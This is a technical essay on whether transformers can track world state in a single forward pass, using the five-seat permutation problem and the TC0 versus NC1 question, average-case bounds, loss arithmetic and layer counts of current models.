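Earlier proofs that transformers can run any algorithm assumed arbitrarily powerful feedforward steps and infinite precision, which would let a single number hold the entire text. Real models typically use 16 or 32 bits per number. A limit of $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the text, eventually exceeds what any real machine provides, so on long texts this assumption gives the transformer more precision than a real one has.

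Without a limit on width, a shallow network could memorize every answer. Five seats allow ten different trades, so there are $10^{100}$ sequences of a hundred trades, and a network with one unit for each sequence would need only a few layers. Liu and colleagues mention a compromise in which each of $\sqrt{T}$ layers handles $\sqrt{T}$ consecutive updates, but this still requires a width exponential in $\sqrt{T}$ unless the network exploits the automaton's structure. A trained model has a fixed width, so it easily meets the polynomial limit on width. The limit also allows vectors to widen as texts get longer. A single lookup table can't cover these wider vectors, but the network processes them through weighted sums, which the addition circuit can handle.

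The bound also assumes that depth stays the same for all lengths. If depth could grow with the length of the story, the obstacle would disappear. Liu and colleagues construct transformers that simulate any finite automaton for $T$ steps with depth proportional to $\log T$.

The bound would still hold if the weights changed with input length, as long as the depth stayed constant, because a circuit family may use an unrelated circuit for each length. A real model uses the same weights at every length, which lets the bound rest on a weaker conjecture. To solve the five-seat problem, such a model would need constant-depth circuits that one small-memory machine can write out for every length. This requirement is called a uniformity condition, and such conditions can make impossibility easier to prove. In 1999 Eric Allender proved that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, has no polynomial-size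 constant-depth threshold circuits that meet an even stricter uniformity condition. No one has proved this without a uniformity condition.

### Fixed-length numbers and the light switch

Real machines use a fixed number of bits per number, however long the text gets. Zhiyuan Li and others proved in 2024 that under this limit, if the network rounds after each operation, a forward pass is in AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates. Rounding interferes with counting. In one common 16-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. Earlier work by Michael Hahn, and by Yiding Hao and colleagues, had also put transformers in AC0, but only those restricted to hard attention, a simplified form of attention.

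Since AC0 provably does not contain parity, a constant-precision transformer of fixed depth cannot track a light switch through arbitrarily long sequences, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. It cannot track the five seats either, because when the people in seats 1 and 2 either trade places or stay put at each step, where they end up depends on whether the number of trades is odd or even.

The failure is also not confined to rare inputs. For a random sequence of $n$ flips and non-flips, a circuit of size $S$ and depth $d$ without majority gates gets the parity right with probability at most

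$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2^{-\kappa n/(\log S)^{d-1}}$$

for some constant $\kappa > 0$. He and colleagues take this bound from work by Johan Håstad. For polynomial $S$ and fixed $d$, it approaches a coin toss as $n$ grows.

This version needs no conjecture, but it reveals less about composition. It rules out the five-seat task for the same reason as the light switch, so it can't explain why five seats should be harder than four. It also assumes rounding after every operation, while real hardware often keeps extra digits during a long sum. Arguing that the five-seat task is hard for a reason that doesn't apply to the light switch still requires the log-precision bound and the conjecture.

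### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

The question still appears to be open as of December 2026. In September, He and colleagues listed it as open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogs 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October, and none of the titles mentions a separation of the two classes.

The proven lower bounds for TC0 are much weaker than those most researchers believe hold. According to *Push the ACC0 lower-bound frontier below NQP*, an entry in a collection of open problems, no one knows even whether TC0 circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no one has proved explicit lower bounds beyond a small constant depth. It also shows that studying neural networks directly doesn't avoid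 the difficulty, because even a weak proof that some explicit yes-or-no function requires growing depth in ordinary networks with bounded-precision weights would give the missing lower bound for threshold circuits.

One reason for the slow progress is the natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Many lower-bound proofs identify an efficiently testable property that most functions have but no easy function has. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later constructed functions in TC0 that seem impossible to tell apart from random ones. If they are, no such property exists for TC0, because testing for it would distinguish these functions from random ones. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would then need a different method.

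The recent refutation of another conjecture in complexity theory gives some reason for caution about relying on TC0 ≠ NC1. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the standard problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, requires time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, giving an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the derived results may still be true. The five-seat bound, however, would be false if its conjecture were refuted, because it is true exactly when TC0 ≠ NC1.

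In November, Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI published proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix using only additions and multiplications takes at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations, which grows faster than any polynomial. But Fortnow argues in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, since algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. He considers P versus NP still "far out of reach for man or machine".

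Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, is more optimistic about new proofs. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, an old technique that should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and the new proofs raised it to 96. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels close, and that he also expects more surprising algorithms. For TC0 and NC1, the concern is an algorithm that shows the two classes are equal. That would overturn far less of what researchers believe than P = NP would, because TC0 and NC1 are much closer together than P and NP are thought to be.

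### What would settle the question

Finding constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits for the five-seat problem would be enough to show that TC0 and NC1 are equal. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to look for evidence. If a model trained on such a problem generalized perfectly to harder instances, this would hint that the problem is in TC0.

In the other direction, a surprisingly modest lower bound would do. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed this in 2010 for the problem of evaluating Boolean formulas, and the five seats illustrate why. Suppose constant-depth circuits with $n^k$ wires could solve the five-seat problem. Cut a story with $n$ trades into blocks of $n^\delta$ trades, and use a small copy of the circuit to find the net effect of each block. The first round then needs

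$$n^{1-\delta} \cdot n^{\delta k} = n^{1 + \delta(k-1)}$$

wires. It leaves a shorter story with $n^{1-\delta}$ permutations, and after about $1/\delta$ such rounds only one permutation remains. The depth is still constant, and choosing a small $\delta$ brings the exponent as close to 1 as desired. So if someone proved that the five-seat problem requires $n^{1.01}$ wires at every constant depth, TC0 and NC1 would have to differ.

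*TC0 wires*, another entry in the collection of open problems, gives the best known bound for parity, which falls just short of this. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits, with $c \approx 2.41$. The bound also applies to the five-seat problem, which includes parity as a special case. The exponent is about 1.07 at depth 3 but only about 1.00015 at depth 10, and it keeps falling toward 1 as depth increases.

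Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that TC0 and NC1 differ if, for every $c > 1$ and all sufficiently large $d$, some NC1-complete problem requires $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires at depth $d$. The exponent can therefore fall toward 1 as depth grows, provided it falls slowly. The known bound has this form, but its constant $c$ is too large. No one had improved the constant by August 2026, and the natural proofs barrier still applies in full.

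If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the simulation of transformers by threshold circuits would still be correct, since it doesn't depend on the conjecture that they differ. The light switch bound for constant precision would also still hold. Transformers would still be unable to solve problems thought to lie beyond NC1, provided other conjectures are true. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations, which no log-precision transformer can do in one pass for systems of every size unless logspace-uniform TC0 equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

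Equality would mean that circuits for following the five seats exist, but not that a trained model implements them. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with $2d$ layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth $d$ written out in its input. If equality holds, such a transformer could follow the five seats in one pass, given the right circuit in its prompt.

### From the worst case to a typical sequence

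A worst-case bound leaves open how often a model fails. The theorem would be satisfied if a transformer got a single sequence wrong at each length, which no one would notice in practice. He and colleagues therefore study the best average accuracy that shallow circuits can achieve. They define the ceiling of a task as

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d, s) = \sup_{C} \Pr_{x,r}\left[C(x, r) = y(x)\right],$$

where $C$ ranges over threshold circuits of depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$, $x$ is an input of length $n$ drawn from a given distribution, $r$ is a string of random bits the circuit may use, and $y(x)$ is the right answer. The definition fixes $d$ and $s$ in advance because a large enough lookup table could answer every question of any one length.

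They then distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. It is average-case serial if the best accuracy such circuits can reach stays below 1 by some constant once inputs are long enough. It is maximally serial if that best accuracy is no better than guessing, up to an error smaller than $n^{-k}$ for every $k$.

The table below gives the ceilings for word problems with uniformly random elements. The last two rows assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is the group of rotations of a dial with 60 positions, and $A_4$ consists of the 12 even permutations of four objects.

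| Group | Elements | Chance of a correct guess | Ceiling | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | not serial |
| $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | not serial |
| $S_5$ | 120 | 1/120 | about 1/60 | average-case serial |
| $A_5$ | 60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | maximally serial |

In $S_5$, a circuit can guess a product of permutations with twice the accuracy of chance. It counts the odd permutations to determine whether the product is odd or even, then guesses one of the 60 elements with that parity. In $A_5$, every element is even, so parity doesn't narrow the candidates.

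The proof that shallow circuits can do no better relies on a way of disguising any sequence as a random one. Take a word $g_1, \dots, g_n$ in $A_5$, draw random elements $h_0, \dots, h_n$ of the group, and replace each $g_i$ with

$$\tilde g_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i.$$

In the product of the new word, each $h_i$ between two neighbors meets its own inverse and cancels:

$$\tilde g_1 \tilde g_2 \cdots \tilde g_n = h_0^{-1}\,(g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n)\, h_n.$$

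The new word is uniformly random, whatever the original was, and undoing $h_0$ and $h_n$ recovers the original product. If a shallow circuit were right for 99 percent of random words, one could solve a difficult word by randomizing it many times, running the circuit on all the versions in parallel and taking the most common answer. All of this fits in constant depth, so a shallow circuit that solved typical words could be used to build one that solves the hardest words.

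If a circuit is only slightly better than chance, its most common answer could be wrong. He and colleagues therefore look at the error, the group element by which an answer differs from the true product. The disguise conjugates the error by $h_0$, turning $\varepsilon$ into $h_0 \varepsilon h_0^{-1}$. As a result, the distribution of errors is the same for every original word, and the solver can store it as a table of 60 probabilities. It then picks the candidate product that makes the observed answers fit the table.

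If two candidates fit about equally well, the table must stay almost the same when multiplied by some element $u$ other than the identity, and therefore also by every conjugate of $u$. In $A_5$ these conjugates generate the whole group, so all 60 probabilities would be nearly equal and the circuit would be right only about one time in 60. This contradicts the assumption that it beats chance. In $S_5$ the conjugates of an even $u$ generate only the even permutations, so the same argument gives a bound of about 1/60 instead of 1/120.

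Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved the underlying hardness result for $A_5$ in 2013. As He and colleagues restate it, the result assumes only TC0 ≠ NC1 and holds for infinitely many word lengths. To get the ceiling for all sufficiently large lengths, He and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that every family of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits fails on some word at every sufficiently large length.

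Miles and Viola's result also covers questions about a single seat. They show that a shallow circuit's output has almost the same distribution whatever the product of the word is. A random even permutation is equally likely to put any of the five people in seat 3, so a shallow circuit can correctly identify who sits there only about one time in five, no better than chance.

All these figures depend on how the sequences are chosen. In the $A_5$ case, each step is equally likely to be any of the 60 even permutations, unlike seat changes in most stories. He and colleagues also consider sequences of any length, almost all of which have at most three steps that move anybody. A shallow circuit can find those steps by counting and look up their product, so the ceiling is close to 1. The task is still inherently serial, because no shallow circuit handles the rare sequences with many moves.

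## Which claims about world state the bound affects

According to the prediction-requires-state argument, a model that predicts text well holds the world state. The circuit bound implies that a single forward pass can't always compute that state. The bound limits prediction only if perfect prediction requires the state, so the two claims are compatible.

### Combining the two arguments

Imagine a source that writes stories of any length about five people in five seats. It begins with a seating. Each later token is usually one of the 120 permutations, chosen at random, but now and then it is a cue, and the token after a cue names the complete current seating. An optimal predictor gives every possible next token its true probability after every possible text. Then:

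1. After a cue, the true probability is 1 for the current seating and 0 for the other 119, so an optimal predictor's output gives away the product of all the permutations so far.
2. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no forward pass of fixed depth (with polynomial width and numbers of logarithmic length) computes that product correctly for stories of every length.
3. Therefore no such forward pass is an optimal predictor of this source.

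The first line of the argument is a provable version of "prediction requires state", and the conclusion depends on it. The bound implies that the model is not an optimal predictor, but the claim remains true of optimal predictors. It is therefore a mistake to cite the bound as showing that perfect prediction doesn't require state.

A more general version of the first line comes from *Computational Mechanics*, a theoretical work on optimal prediction. It puts two histories in the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after either history. For the seat source, leaving aside whether a cue has just appeared, the causal states are the 120 seatings. *Computational Mechanics* proves that any grouping of histories that predicts the future as well as the full history does must keep different causal states apart, except for histories with a total probability of zero. Because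 of this exception, the result doesn't constrain how a predictor handles long sequences of seat changes if the source never produces them.

Keeping the states apart also requires little of a transformer, because the whole text is available to it and already distinguishes the 120 seatings. A model that stored the text and computed nothing would meet the requirement. The output has to identify the seating only after a cue. Between cues, the next permutation is random regardless of the seating, so even an optimal next-token predictor doesn't need to update the seating after each event.

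Sutskever and Hinton claim only that models predict well, not optimally. To conclude that models track world state, they need the further premise that a nearly optimal predictor nearly has the state. The bound doesn't settle whether this premise is true.

### Four versions of the claim

How much damage the bound does depends on what someone claims about a single forward pass.

| Claim about one forward pass | Does the bound refute it? |
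|---|---|
| It computes the exact state at every length | Yes, if the updates include a nonsolvable group and TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| It computes the exact state up to some length | No |
| It computes an approximate or partial state | Only some readings |
| It computes the exact state in solvable domains | Not with log precision; with constant precision, yes for any domain that includes a light switch |

The refutation of the claim that a model tracks exact state at every story length applies to its activations as well as its answers. If a probe could read the correct seating from the activations however long the story was, even when the model named the wrong person, the forward pass and the probe together would solve the five-seat problem. Because a probe is a shallow computation, the two would form a constant-depth circuit, which the bound rules out. The activations could still contain the state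 in a form that takes more depth to decode as the story gets longer, but the text of the story already contains it in that form.

The bound doesn't rule out a claim that covers only sequences up to some length, because a large enough fixed-depth circuit can get all of them right. Evidence about particular lengths has to come from tests. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), for example, a fixed-depth transformer solved the $S_5$ task for up to six permutations and performed at chance for twelve or more. But *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cautions that an asymptotic bound doesn't establish why a model fails on finite inputs. The failure could equally come from how the model was trained.

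The bound rules out some claims that a model tracks "approximate state", but not others. It rules out the claim that a model can name the full seating correctly after most long sequences of random permutations, because accuracy on that task is at most about 1 in 60. Getting most of the seats right each time is no easier, because with random even permutations a shallow circuit does no better than chance on any single seat. The bound is compatible with claims about only some facts, such as whether the number of swaps is odd or even, or the latest color of a door. It is also compatible with claims limited to stories in which few people move.

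At most, the bound allows transformers to track state exactly at every length in solvable domains, and some transformers can do this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that certain transformers recognize exactly the solvable regular languages. But training does not always produce a transformer that tracks state exactly, even in a solvable domain. The same paper shows that the problems on which transformers are thought to generalize to longer inputs exclude some in which each update simply overwrites a variable. He et al. trained small transformers on the solvable group $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ without letting them write intermediate steps. At 128 elements, the models got only a quarter of the products right, although a perfect shallow circuit exists, because they had learned just the part of the answer that counting provides, which leaves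 four candidates.

Small details can change whether a domain is solvable, such as a fifth person joining four who trade seats. The wording of the text matters too. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is NC1-complete if the text gives each move as a starting square and a target square. Their proof turns any sequence of seat trades into a chess game by swapping two black pieces in twelve moves while White moves one piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Standard notation also names the piece that moves, which may make the problem easier. Merrill and colleagues also say that a common test with objects in boxes is not NC1-complete in its usual format, but that a story about people trading coins is. A claim about world state therefore has to specify both the world and how the text describes changes to it.

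### What a lost seating costs

Training minimizes loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. When the text reveals a full seating, an optimal predictor has a loss of 0. A predictor that knows only whether the number of swaps is odd or even spreads its probability over 60 seatings and pays $\ln 60 \approx 4.09$ nats. If the text names the five people one at a time instead, the cost is the same:

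$$\ln 5 + \ln 4 + \ln 3 = \ln 60,$$

because once three people have seats, the parity determines where the other two go.

For long random sequences, no forward pass can do noticeably better. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a shallow predictor gives to the true seating $y$. Someone who guesses by drawing a seating at random from the predictor's probabilities is right with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[q(y)] \;\ge\; e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln q(y)]} \;=\; e^{-\text{average loss}}.$$

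The inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. If the average loss were below $\ln 60$ by some fixed amount, the guesses would be right more often than 1 time in 60, by a fixed margin. Drawing a guess is a shallow computation, so a shallow computation would then exceed the ceiling.

Now suppose that one token in 10,000 is such a reveal. The average loss rises by

$$\frac{\ln 60}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0004 \text{ nats per token}.$$

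If the loss would otherwise be 2 nats per token, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rises from 7.389 to 7.392. A model could fail at every one of these reveals with little effect on its average loss. How common such reveals are in ordinary text would have to be measured separately.

Low average loss can still be evidence that a model computes the state if we know how close the loss is to the optimum. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average excess over the optimal loss, and let $f$ be the share of tokens that are reveals. The expected excess can't be negative at any token, because no predictor beats the true probabilities on average, so the average excess at reveals is at most $\varepsilon/f$. If $f$ is 1/10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001 nats, the excess is at most 0.1 nats per reveal. The model then typically gives the right seating a probability of about 90 percent, which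 would be good evidence that it computes the state. If reveals made up a tenth of the text, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 nats would give the same bound. For ordinary text, though, no one knows the optimal loss to within 0.00001 nats.

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a limit on how much a predictor can lose by ignoring the distant past. Let $I$ be the mutual information between past and future, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The best predictor that uses only the last $\ell$ tokens has an average excess loss of at most $I/\ell$, because a surprising token carries information about the history outside the window and then stays in the window for the next $\ell$ predictions. If a process has $k$ hidden states, $I$ is at most $\ln k$. With 120 seatings and a window of 10,000 tokens, the excess is at most $4.79/10{,}000$,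 or about 0.0005 nats per token, even if the dependence on the past never fades. The theorem concerns memory, not depth, so it doesn't establish whether a shallow network could compute this best short-window prediction. Sharan and colleagues regard average error as a poor metric where long-range dependence matters, and suggest scoring a model only at selected points, as a question-answering test does.

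During training, the average loss can fall smoothly to near its floor while the model is still close to guessing on some kinds of token. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual answer tokens in an artificial task. For most tokens, the loss stayed near the level of a blind guess, then dropped almost to zero within a short interval. These drops came at different times for different tokens, so the average declined smoothly.

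Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can predict valid next tokens almost perfectly without any information about the state of the world. They prove that, for worlds with finitely many states, a model whose possible next tokens are exactly the valid ones after every history has recovered the full set of sequences the world allows. To show that nearly exact prediction doesn't guarantee this, they describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 proposes only valid moves in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

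One set of tests compares the multi-step continuations a model accepts after different histories. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states should eventually allow different ones. Transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan failed these tests even though they chose valid turns almost every time, and their route planning broke down when researchers forced detours.

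Whether accurate prediction requires recovering the state, then, depends on how sharply the predicted tokens distinguish one state from another. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* (2026) expresses this as a general inequality, in which a prediction error of $L$ limits the error in recovering the state to at most $\omega(2L)$. Here $\omega$ measures ambiguity, meaning how far apart two states can be while giving nearly the same values for whatever the model has to predict. If the text never depends on who sits where, every seating gives the same values, so even perfect prediction doesn't determine the seating.

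### Context windows are finite

Every real model has a limit on how much text it can read, so a theorem about what happens at every length may seem irrelevant to a model with, say, a million-token context window.

For the context windows that exist today, the bound doesn't rule out that some setting of the weights follows every seat change in a single pass. A network that merges neighboring permutations in pairs needs about 20 rounds for a million of them, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Frontier models have around a hundred layers, which leaves about five per round.

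A defender of the claim that language models track world state might also argue that finite limits don't normally count against a method. An eight-digit pocket calculator can add, even though it fails on longer numbers, because its method would still work if it had more digits. Perhaps a transformer similarly has a general method for tracking state and just runs out of layers.

Some evidence suggests that transformers don't always learn one method that works across sequence lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained models to add up to ten numbers modulo 5. They measured how many training examples a single model needed to learn every length, and how many were needed in total when a separate model learned each length. If the single model uses one method throughout, practice at one length should help with the others, and the separate models should need more data in total. Recurrent networks showed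 this pattern in most formats. Transformers needed about as much data to learn all lengths together as to learn them separately, or more. When they had to write out the partial sums after the problem, the separate models needed only 0.28 times as much data as the single model. Addition modulo 5 is commutative, so shallow circuits exist for it at every length, and the bound can't have prevented the transformers from finding a shared method.

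Because existing models have finite context windows, the theorem does not prove that any of them fails to track world state, but the finite window is no evidence that they succeed.

### People lose track too

In Drożdż and Heilbron's experiment, human readers made mistakes about who is where far more often than large models did. No one concludes from such mistakes that people have no model of the world, so it seems unfair to hold language models to a stricter standard.

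But the comparison depends on how much time the person gets. Someone who hears the trades one at a time can update the seating after each, so the number of steps in their reasoning grows with the story. If they miss one trade, exactly two people end up in each other's places, however many trades follow. For example, a listener who misses the second trade in the story of Ana and the others, between seats 3 and 5, will put Ana in seat 2 and Eli in seat 5, when it should be the other way round, and have everyone else right. A listener with pencil and paper can avoid this mistake.

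A forward pass is more fairly compared to a person who sees a page of forty trades for half a second and must then name whoever is in seat 3. The transformer does process every token, but only in a fixed number of consecutive steps. He and his colleagues discuss Jev, a commercial model that always answers in one pass. They class it as a "System One" model, after Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, and expect it to do well at jobs like classification and routing but no better than guessing on the hardest tracking tasks.

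We would say that the person with half a second understands seats but doesn't know who is in seat 3. The human comparison therefore supports the claim that a model knows how the world works, such as what a trade does to a seating, but not the claim that it knows the current state. The bound doesn't undermine the first claim.

### Partial trackers may hold real state

Another objection is that a model can track world state without tracking it exactly. It may follow only some aspects of a situation, or follow them with some error, and still have an internal state that corresponds to the world and guides its predictions.

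There is good evidence for this in artificial settings. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. An optimal predictor of such a process assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities, called its belief state, after every token. Shai and colleagues could read these probabilities from the transformers' activations with a linear map. The belief states also contained information about the entire future, beyond the next token the models had learned to predict.

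Research on agents gives limited support to the same conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (2025) accurately reconstructed the rules of an environment from the choices of an agent that did well on average at long-horizon goals but failed completely at some. Those rules describe how actions change the world, not its state after a long history. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers agents that can't observe everything and have to bet on future observations. To do well on average, such an agent must predict well enough to pick the better side of most bets. But even perfect betting doesn't, in general, reveal the agent's full predictive state. A fair bet shows only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely, so it would bet the same way whether it was 60 or 95 percent confident.

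A state that is only partly right, or that the model recomputes for each prediction, may also become inconsistent. Mozer and colleagues give the example of models that switch between two meanings of an ambiguous word during a conversation without detecting the contradiction.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how a shallow network can hold a belief state, using a one-layer transformer trained on a process with three hidden states. Optimal updating is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before, and attention can't do this within a layer. Instead, attention added up a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence, and the feedforward step turned the sum into a close match for the optimal beliefs. In the paper's illustrated example,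 the weight on an earlier token shrank by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, so a token ten places back had about 0.25% of the current token's weight.

This works because the process's hidden state keeps changing at random, so old evidence soon stops mattering. Early seat changes, however, continue to matter, because every permutation can be undone. In a story with a thousand permutations, replacing the first with a different one always changes who sits where at the end.

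## How long a sequence a fixed number of layers can handle

An early seat change still affects the final seating however many follow it, but a network can merge neighboring changes in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, instead of working through them in order. Each round halves the number of permutations, so 1,024 of them take 10 rounds and about a million take 20.

### Eight trades in three rounds

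Suppose four more trades follow the first four in the story of Ana and the others: seats 1 and 2, seats 2 and 4, seats 4 and 5, and finally seats 1 and 5. Below, $(1\,3)$ is the trade between seats 1 and 3, and $(1\,5\,3)$ moves the person in seat 1 to seat 5, the one in seat 5 to seat 3, and the one in seat 3 to seat 1.

| | Permutations, in order |
|---|---|
| Story | $(1\,3)$, $(3\,5)$, $(2\,3)$, $(3\,4)$, $(1\,2)$, $(2\,4)$, $(4\,5)$, $(1\,5)$ |
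| Round 1 | $(1\,5\,3)$, $(2\,4\,3)$, $(1\,4\,2)$, $(1\,5\,4)$ |
| Round 2 | $(1\,5\,2\,4\,3)$, $(2\,5\,4)$ |
| Round 3 | $(1\,4\,3)$ |

In the first merge, the person in seat 1 moves to seat 3 and then to seat 5, the person in seat 3 moves to seat 1 and stays there, and the person in seat 5 moves to seat 3. That gives $(1\,5\,3)$. The other merges work the same way. In the last line, Ana ends up in seat 4, Dev in seat 3 and Chloe in seat 1, and Ben and Eli are where they started. Carrying out the eight trades one at a time gives the same seating.

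Each merge is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The merges within a round don't depend on each other, so they can all happen at once.

Until the end, the tree contains the effects of consecutive trades, not seatings. The entry $(2\,5\,4)$ is the combined effect of the last four trades, regardless of who was sitting where before them. The seating after the sixth trade never appears. Liu and colleagues point out that transformers' activations in general may likewise encode transformations of the state instead of states.

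A variant of the method produces the seating after every trade in the same number of rounds. In each round, every position combines its result, which covers a stretch of trades ending at that position, with the result for the stretch just before it. Position 7 has the combined effect of trades 6 and 7 after one round, trades 4 to 7 after two, and trades 1 to 7 after three. Each position needs only its own result and those from earlier positions, as in a language model.

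### Logarithmic depth is enough

The same method works for any finite automaton, and Liu and colleagues use it to build their logarithmic-depth transformers. For an automaton with $|Q|$ states, these transformers need vectors of size $O(|Q|)$ and feedforward steps of width $O(|Q|^2)$, regardless of input length. But the construction needs different weights for each input length, and it uses a simplified transformer that differs from real models.

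Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed most of these restrictions. For any regular language, they construct a transformer that repeats one block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies nine final layers, where $n$ is the input length. The same weights work at every length. The proof still assumes idealized attention, in which each head attends equally to the top-scoring positions and ignores the rest.

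If the layers don't have to repeat, fewer are enough:

$$d = 4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5.$$

A round takes several layers here because the network must also work out which positions to merge and must erase intermediate results it no longer needs. Solving the formula for length gives the number of tokens a fixed depth is guaranteed to handle, which is 64 for 32 layers and 262,144 for 80 layers. Every four additional layers double this length. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 instead because it leaves out the rounding.

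Extra width is a poor substitute for extra depth. Unless TC0 = NC1, a fixed-depth model's width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the sequence length to track the five seats.

A network could halve the number of rounds in the tree by merging four permutations at a time instead of two, but its lookup table would grow from 14,400 entries to $120^4$, about 207 million. Merging 16 at a time would combine a million permutations in five rounds, with a table of about $10^{33}$ entries.

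### Layer counts of current models

Comparing these figures with real models requires knowing the models' layer counts, which developers of closed models often don't publish. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), for example, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but found no description of the model's architecture in the documentation it cites.

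Open-weight models have close to the number of layers the formula gives, some slightly more and some slightly fewer. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and a context window of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) tokens, a length for which the formula gives 85 layers. However, only 24 of the 93 layers use full attention. The other 69 use a kind that needs less computation and carries a running summary along the text, and the theorem doesn't cover such a mixture.

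An earlier model in the series has 61 layers and a context window of 256K tokens, according to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. By the formula, 77 layers are enough for a window that long, while 61 are guaranteed to be enough for only 16,384 tokens. The model might still handle the full window, because the formula gives a sufficient number of layers, not the minimum. Stories also contain fewer updates than tokens. If an English sentence about a seat trade takes ten tokens, the window holds about 26,000 trades, which lowers the formula's figure to 65 layers, plus any layers needed to read the sentences.

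A model has the capacity to track world state throughout its context window if a single setting of its weights would give the correct state for every text that fits in the window. Such a setting may well exist for models with around a hundred layers.

Such a model might still have little capacity for anything else, because the construction uses the layers for a single task and a language model needs them for everything it does. The state must also be ready early enough to be useful. If a seating is ready only at layer 85 of 93, eight layers remain for any reasoning that depends on it, and the lower layers can't use it even at later tokens.

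Mozer and colleagues describe a case where this seems to cause errors. Lepori and colleagues found that a nine-billion-parameter model reading a story about a fishing trip settled on the riverside meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers. When the model was later asked about a cash machine at the bank, its lower layers had no access to that interpretation, and it answered as if the story were about a financial institution.

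### How far trained transformers get

He and colleagues measured how many updates small transformers learn to follow in one pass. They trained the models on random sequences from $A_5$ without letting them write intermediate steps, but gave them the correct running product as the target at every position. The tracked prefix is the longest stretch from the start over which the model is at least 90 percent accurate at every position.

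| Layers | Tracked prefix (updates) | If each layer after the second doubled it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 8 |
| 4 | about 30 | 32 |
| 8 | about 110 | 512 |

Between two and four layers, the growth is almost exactly what the tree method suggests. Between four and eight it looks much slower, but the comparison used sequences of at most 128 permutations, so it could not test whether the eight-layer model reaches the 512 that the method suggests. At 256, the training budget was too small even for commutative groups. The three values also lie near $2L^2$ for $L$ layers, which gives 8, 32 and 128, so they are compatible with both doubling per layer and much slower growth.

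A larger range of depths gives a clearer picture. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million $A_5$ sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, again with the running product as the target. They recorded the furthest position $n$ at which the best model of each depth was at least 95 percent accurate, and fitted the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8.$$

Doubling the length took nearly five more layers, close to the four in their construction. On the line, a 6-layer model handles about 23 permutations and a 24-layer model about 310. Extending the line to a million permutations gives about 80 layers, but that is far beyond anything they trained.

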